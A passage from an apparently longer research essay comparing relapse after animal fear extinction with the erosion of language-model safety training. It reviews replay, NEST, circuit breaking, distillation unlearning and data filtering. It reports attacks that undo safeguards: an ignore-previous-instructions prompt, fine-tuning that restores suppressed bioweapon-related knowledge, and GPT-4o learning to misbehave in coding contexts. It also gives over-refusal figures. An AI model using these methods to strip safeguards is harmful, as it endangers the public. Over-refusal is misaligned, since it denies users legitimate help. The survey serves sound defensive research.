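The counterpart in language models is to vary the prompts in the corrective training. A developer can keep the request the same and change the text around it, just as an experimenter plays the same tone in different chambers. Mai and Kaczér's experiment supports this method, because harmful advice became much rarer in its original context once the safety examples included sentences from that context. But Mai and Kaczér knew which context to add, while a developer may not, and can only include contexts that somebody has thought of.

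### Reminder cues

A reminder cue is a signal that is present during extinction and again at the test. In experiments that Dunsmoor and colleagues describe, Brooks and Bouton found that such a cue reduced spontaneous recovery and renewal in rats that had learned to expect a reward. The cue came on several seconds before the conditioned stimulus, and only on some extinction trials, which made the rats less likely to treat it as the reason the reward was missing.

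A safety system prompt can play a similar role in a language model, most closely when the model learned to refuse with the same prompt in place. If the developer adds the prompt only afterwards, the likeness is looser, because the model is then following a new instruction and the prompt has no earlier training to bring back.

*DUET* (2026) found that suppression withstood a prompt to ignore previous instructions better when it was trained into a model than when it relied on an instruction. The researchers first used a prefix to make a model withhold what it knew about Harry Potter, and scored how much of this knowledge its answers still contained. The prefix lowered the score from 40.0 to 4.5, but adding the prompt to ignore previous instructions raised it to 37.6. They also trained a copy of the model to behave without the prefix as the original did with it. The copy scored 6.0 without the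 prompt to ignore instructions and 7.3 with it.

Putting the suppression into the weights therefore protected it against this attack. But the test favours the trained copy, because it had no earlier instruction to ignore. Fine-tuning both versions on Harry Potter again would be a harder test. Reminder cues also did little against relearning in rats, even when they reduced renewal.

This remedy can make over-refusal worse, as system prompts did for Llama 2 and Mistral on XSTest.

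### Booster sessions

A booster session is a short round of extra treatment given after the main course has ended. The nearest evidence from animals is that repeated extinction weakens later recoveries of the behaviour but may not stop them.

Developers can do something similar by replaying safety examples whenever they fine-tune a model for another purpose. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested how many examples this takes and which ones work best. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with up to 1,000 safety examples, chosen either at random or by a method that took only refusals of harmful requests, in equal numbers from each category of harm. The harm score runs from 0 to 4, and the attack prompts are harmful requests rewritten to get past a model's safeguards.

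| Safety examples added | Harm score, random examples | Harm score, selected examples | Attacks that succeeded, random examples | Attacks that succeeded, selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.37 | About 58% | About 58% |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

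Careful selection helped most when there were few examples. With 150 examples, it lowered the harm score by a fifth compared with random selection, but with 500 or more, the difference was about the same size as the variation between runs.

Replay is only loosely like a booster session. A patient has a booster session some time after treatment, when some of the fear may have returned, whereas replay happens during the training that would otherwise cause the forgetting. The main experiment also seems to have used the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training to forget, so the examples may have been teaching safety for the first time. Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, which had already had safety training. Its harm score was 1.28 with 50 random examples and 0.83 with 100, but they give no score without examples.

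More safety examples also led to more refusals of harmless XSTest questions, and these refusals kept rising while the gains in safety levelled off. The kernel calculation for "kill a Python process" predicts this pattern.

Poor data may cause some of the over-refusal. The safety dataset contained some needless refusals, such as one that treated a request to research Kentucky's robbery laws as a request for help with a robbery. Random replay would teach the model to repeat such mistakes. But over-refusal also rose when Pham and colleagues replayed only refusals of harmful requests, so cleaning the data would not be enough. Developers could also replay helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or first use contrastive refinement to help the model tell the two kinds of request apart. Researchers would have to test whether either method keeps over-refusal low over several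 rounds of replay.

### Gradual extinction

Latent-cause models suggest that extinction should begin gradually. In the rat experiment that Song and colleagues modelled, one group received five shocks that became steadily rarer during extinction, while another group had ordinary extinction with no shocks. A month later, the first group was less afraid of the tone. In a separate reinstatement experiment, rats on the gradual schedule were also less afraid after two reminder shocks.

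The schedule with increasingly frequent shocks differed from the gradual one on only two trials but worked much less well. Song and colleagues also cite a successful replication in people, and human experiments in which occasional shocks during extinction eliminated spontaneous recovery. But in the later rat experiments, gradually weakening the shocks backfired in a new chamber and with a three-week-old fear.

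No close counterpart has been tested in language models. A developer could phase harmful examples out of the corrective training instead of removing them all at once, as in the experiment proposed earlier to test latent-cause models. But if the remaining harmful examples differed in format from the corrective ones, the model could learn to misbehave when it sees that format, a risk the rat experiments do not address. GPT-4o similarly learned to misbehave in coding contexts when its training mixed insecure code with benign conversations. To avoid this, the developer would have to make the harmful and corrective examples look alike.

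### Replacing the outcome

Novelty-facilitated extinction resembles counterconditioning, but the new outcome is neutral and surprising instead of pleasant. Dunsmoor and colleagues used it in people and rats, replacing the expected shock with a tone. Less fear returned after 24 hours than with ordinary extinction. They suggest surprise keeps the learner's attention on the cue, which speeds up learning.

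*Rewarded extinction increases amygdalar connectivity and stabilizes long-term memory traces* (Keller, Hennings and colleagues, 2021) compared counterconditioning with ordinary extinction in the same 25 people. At first, pictures of both animals and tools came with shocks. Then pictures from one category were followed by a pleasant image (counterconditioning) and pictures from the other by nothing (extinction). A day later, people's expectation of shocks had risen from its level at the end of that phase for the extinguished category, but not for the counterconditioned one.

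A significant rise for one category but not the other does not establish that the two differ. When Keller and colleagues compared the categories directly, they found no significant difference in expected shocks or in sweating. The 23 people who returned about a month later showed no clear difference either. Research on rats is also divided. Keller and colleagues cite one study in which rewarded extinction reduced relapse and another in which counterconditioning prevented relapse less well than extinction did.

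Small samples may explain part of the disagreement. *Retroactive interference* (Jozefowiez, Berruti and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier human studies typically had 24 to 33 people per group. The paper's own experiments were much larger, with 217 people recruited for the first. In them, counterconditioning was better than extinction at changing how pleasant people found a cue, but usually worse at lowering their estimate of how often the old outcome followed it. The differences were only 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two separate groups with 80% reliability takes about 390 people in each.

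Those experiments measured how well each method suppressed what people had learned, but not whether the suppression lasted. Jozefowiez, Witnauer and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual modulation of human associative learning*, tested renewal and found that extinction, counterconditioning and novelty-facilitated extinction were equally open to ABA renewal. This roughly agrees with Rajagopal and Polk's simulations, in which counterconditioning reduced ABA renewal only slightly. But the participants were judging rapid sequences of symbols and pictures on a screen, so the result may not apply to strong fears.

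The closest equivalent to counterconditioning in a language model is training it to give a useful alternative answer instead of a bare refusal. The two are moderately similar, since the model learns something positive to do when the old cue appears. But this training changes the response to a cue, while counterconditioning changes the outcome that follows it. In that respect, the useful answer is more like the replacement response in a resurgence experiment.

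### More natural safety answers

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, developed a version of this approach called naturalness-enhanced safety targets (NEST). They argue that models lose standard refusals easily because these are so unlike the rest of what the models write. When they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, half of its answers began with "I cannot provide information". The most common opening among its answers to 1,000 harmless instructions accounted for only about 1% of them.

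They measure how unnatural an answer is by its perplexity under the original model:

exp[−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*]

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p* is the probability the original model assigned to each token. If every token had a probability of 1/30, the perplexity would be 30.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, or a safe answer written for each request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps and used them for harmful requests it had not seen. A model can therefore learn to refuse without learning much about why a particular request is harmful. Fixed refusals also produced a gradient about eight times as large as the safe answers written for each request, though this measurement used only four prompts.

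Zhang and colleagues produced natural safety answers by asking instruction-tuned models to analyse why each request was harmful and respond accordingly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct mostly just refused, so they first weakened its tendency to refuse by training it on 100 harmful examples and removing a refusal direction from its internal activity. The share of its answers that opened with a standard refusal fell from 93.9% to 0.2%, and the average answer grew from 36 to 117 words.

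The researchers then trained three pretrained models on 1,000 safety examples and 9,000 ordinary ones. To test whether the safety training lasted, they trained the models on another 10,000 ordinary examples. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests before and after this second round.

| Model | Fixed refusals | Ordinary answers from an instruction-tuned model | NEST |
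|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

NEST gave the lowest rate of harmful answers at both stages in all three models, but much of its later advantage came from making the models safer at the start. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose by 30 percentage points after NEST and by 26 after fixed refusals. NEST had the smallest rise of the three methods only in Llama-3-8B. The rises are hard to compare because a model that already gives many harmful answers has less room to get worse. A control with no safety training, like the one Hsiung and colleagues used, would show what share of each method's benefit survived, but a model that gives harmful answers 60% of the time has not kept its safety training in any useful sense.

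Training on maths problems gave clearer evidence of durability. It cut Llama-3-8B's refusal rate for harmful requests from 60.6% to 16.2% when the model had first been trained on fixed refusals, but only from 67.7% to 34.2% when it had first been trained with NEST. The model therefore kept about half of its refusals with NEST and about a quarter with fixed refusals.

It is less certain that naturalness explains the benefit. NEST answers are also longer, more varied and more closely tied to the request. Huang and colleagues found that models lose a varied set of safe answers more slowly, so variety could explain some of the benefit. Higher perplexity went with a larger loss of safety within each model, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67, but the correlation was only 0.28 across all the models combined.

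The best test of naturalness used DPO, with every preferred answer chosen from the same pool of safe answers. After further training, the rate of harmful answers was 58.6% for a model trained to prefer the safe answers with the lowest perplexity and 65.8% for one trained to prefer those with the highest, so naturalness seems to help a little. NEST's selection rule, which combines scores for safety and helpfulness, led to a rate of 60.8%, almost the same as choosing safe answers at random (61.0%). Compared with preference pairs from an existing dataset, NEST lowered the final rate by only two to four percentage points in three models.

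NEST did not reduce over-refusal. Immediately after safety training, Llama-3-8B refused 9.6% of the harmless XSTest questions with NEST and 9.2% with fixed refusals, a difference smaller than the variation of about one point between repeated judgments of the same answers. Refusal rates on the harmful questions were also close, at 75.5% and 76.0%, so explaining a refusal evidently did not help the model decide when to refuse.

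Longer answers might also reveal dangerous details. NEST produced the fewest answers with at least moderately specific harmful content, but by a stricter standard it did slightly worse than fixed refusals (5.2% against 4.0%). Adding recovery examples to NEST raised the final rate of harmful answers in all three models. A larger share of safety examples in training made the suppression more durable but lowered the quality of ordinary answers.

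### Disrupting a recalled memory

The remedies so far mostly add new learning, but another approach tries to weaken the old memory directly. When an animal recalls a memory, the memory may become unstable for a while before the brain stores it again, a process called reconsolidation. In a study from 2000 that Dunsmoor and colleagues describe, Karim Nader's team reminded rats of a fear and then injected the amygdala with a drug that blocks protein production. The fear was effectively gone afterwards.

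The drug is not safe for people, so researchers looked for other methods. Marie Monfils and colleagues reported in 2009 that extinction alone could work if it began about ten minutes after a single reminder. In their rats, this prevented spontaneous recovery, renewal, reinstatement and rapid relearning. A human study found that less fear returned, even a year later. But other laboratories failed to replicate the effect in rodents in 2010 and in people in 2012.

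Results with propranolol, a safer drug that dampens the effects of adrenaline, are also mixed. In one study, people with a fear of spiders took it after two minutes near a spider and were still less fearful a year later. In laboratory experiments, it sometimes reduced the startle response but not sweating, and sometimes affected neither.

The method by Monfils and colleagues also raises a theoretical problem. The first trial of ordinary extinction is itself a reminder, so it is unclear why the trials that follow do not have the same effect as they do in this method. Until researchers know which conditions make a memory unstable, they can't say whether a failed replication refutes the method or did not meet those conditions.

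Circuit breaking comes closest to this approach in language models. Developers run harmful text through the model and train it so that its internal activity no longer resembles what the text used to produce. They also train the model to keep its activity on harmless text the same. PEARL and recovery examples similarly present the start of a harmful answer before correcting it. The likeness is loose, because recalling a memory may make it temporarily easier to change in the brain, while a model's weights are equally open to change at any time during training.

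In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how durable circuit breaking is. At first, circuit breaking suppressed a model's knowledge of biology related to biological weapons about as well as their own method did. But the knowledge quickly returned when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The unrelated text cannot have retaught the model this biology, so circuit breaking must have left much of it in the weights.

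### Unlearning followed by distillation

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by moving the wanted behaviour into a new network. In distillation, one network, the student, learns to reproduce another network's probabilities for each token. A student that starts from random weights has no old knowledge that could remain hidden after training.

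Their first experiment is one of the fairest tests of relearning in language models. The researchers trained a small network on English and Korean, and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual network to match the English-only network's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a third network, starting from random weights, to match the same outputs. When they trained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual network learned it much faster than the others. They got the same result in an arithmetic experiment, where the skills to be removed were multiplication and division.

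The third network serves as a control, which He and colleagues' cheating experiment lacked. The faster relearning therefore shows that some trace of Korean survived in the weights, even though it was almost undetectable in the network's outputs. This supports the prediction of rapid reacquisition for skills and knowledge, but a tendency such as cheating may behave differently.

In practice, developers would not have an ideal network to copy. Lee and colleagues used existing unlearning methods to suppress a skill, then distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialised network. The distilled models relearned the skill much more slowly than the suppressed models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a network that had never learned it. The protection depends on how well the initial unlearning works. One unlearning method left a model with 62% accuracy on the arithmetic it was meant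 to keep and 6.8% on the arithmetic it was meant to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for another method. Distilling the first of these models gave less protection than distilling the second.

Training a new network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one only partly:

*θ*′ = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*

Here *θ* is the suppressed model's weights, *N* is random noise, *β* sets the size of the noise, and *α* sets how much of the old weights to remove. With *α* at 0.6, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. Distillation then repairs the wanted behaviour. A larger *α* removes more of the hidden skill but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60–80% as much compute as the retraining.

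The language experiments used networks with only 100 million weights. For a leading model, even 60% of the training cost would be very large. The cost matters less to developers who already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, since they could suppress the unwanted skill before distilling. The method has no equivalent in animals or people, because healthy habits cannot be moved into a new brain.

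### Preventing the first learning

The most direct way to avoid relapse is never to teach the behaviour. The equivalent in animal experiments is a control rat that has never heard the tone followed by a shock.

O'Brien and colleagues tried this with models of 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A simple filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to dangerous biology. One version removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main pretraining data. In the final stage of training, another version used a small classifier to identify the harmless flagged documents and put them back. Running the filters took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

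The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about the dangerous biology. They still did much worse on those questions after the researchers fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of text about the subject, over 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning had consistently undone earlier safeguards added after pretraining within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, as we would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

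Adding false information did not improve on this. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on biology papers rewritten to include errors, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. The models learned the real facts at most slightly more slowly, and their scores on the dangerous questions often rose. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on the tests.

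Filtering removes knowledge, but a model can still use information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given questions with such a passage. Filtering is also less suited to general tendencies than to specialised facts. A developer can remove papers about altering viruses, but examples of lying or cheating occur throughout ordinary writing, and a model may need them to understand what people do.

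Filtering offers more durable protection without directly increasing over-refusal, because it does not train the model to refuse. It can still make the model less useful by removing harmless material. In the final stage of training, the classifier returned nearly half of the documents that the word list had flagged. The list had reacted to words without regard to context, much like a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process. Legitimate researchers may also need the dangerous material itself. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model's weights private could let trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, connect the model to a separate database of this knowledge, so that it could answer their questions without having been trained on the subject.
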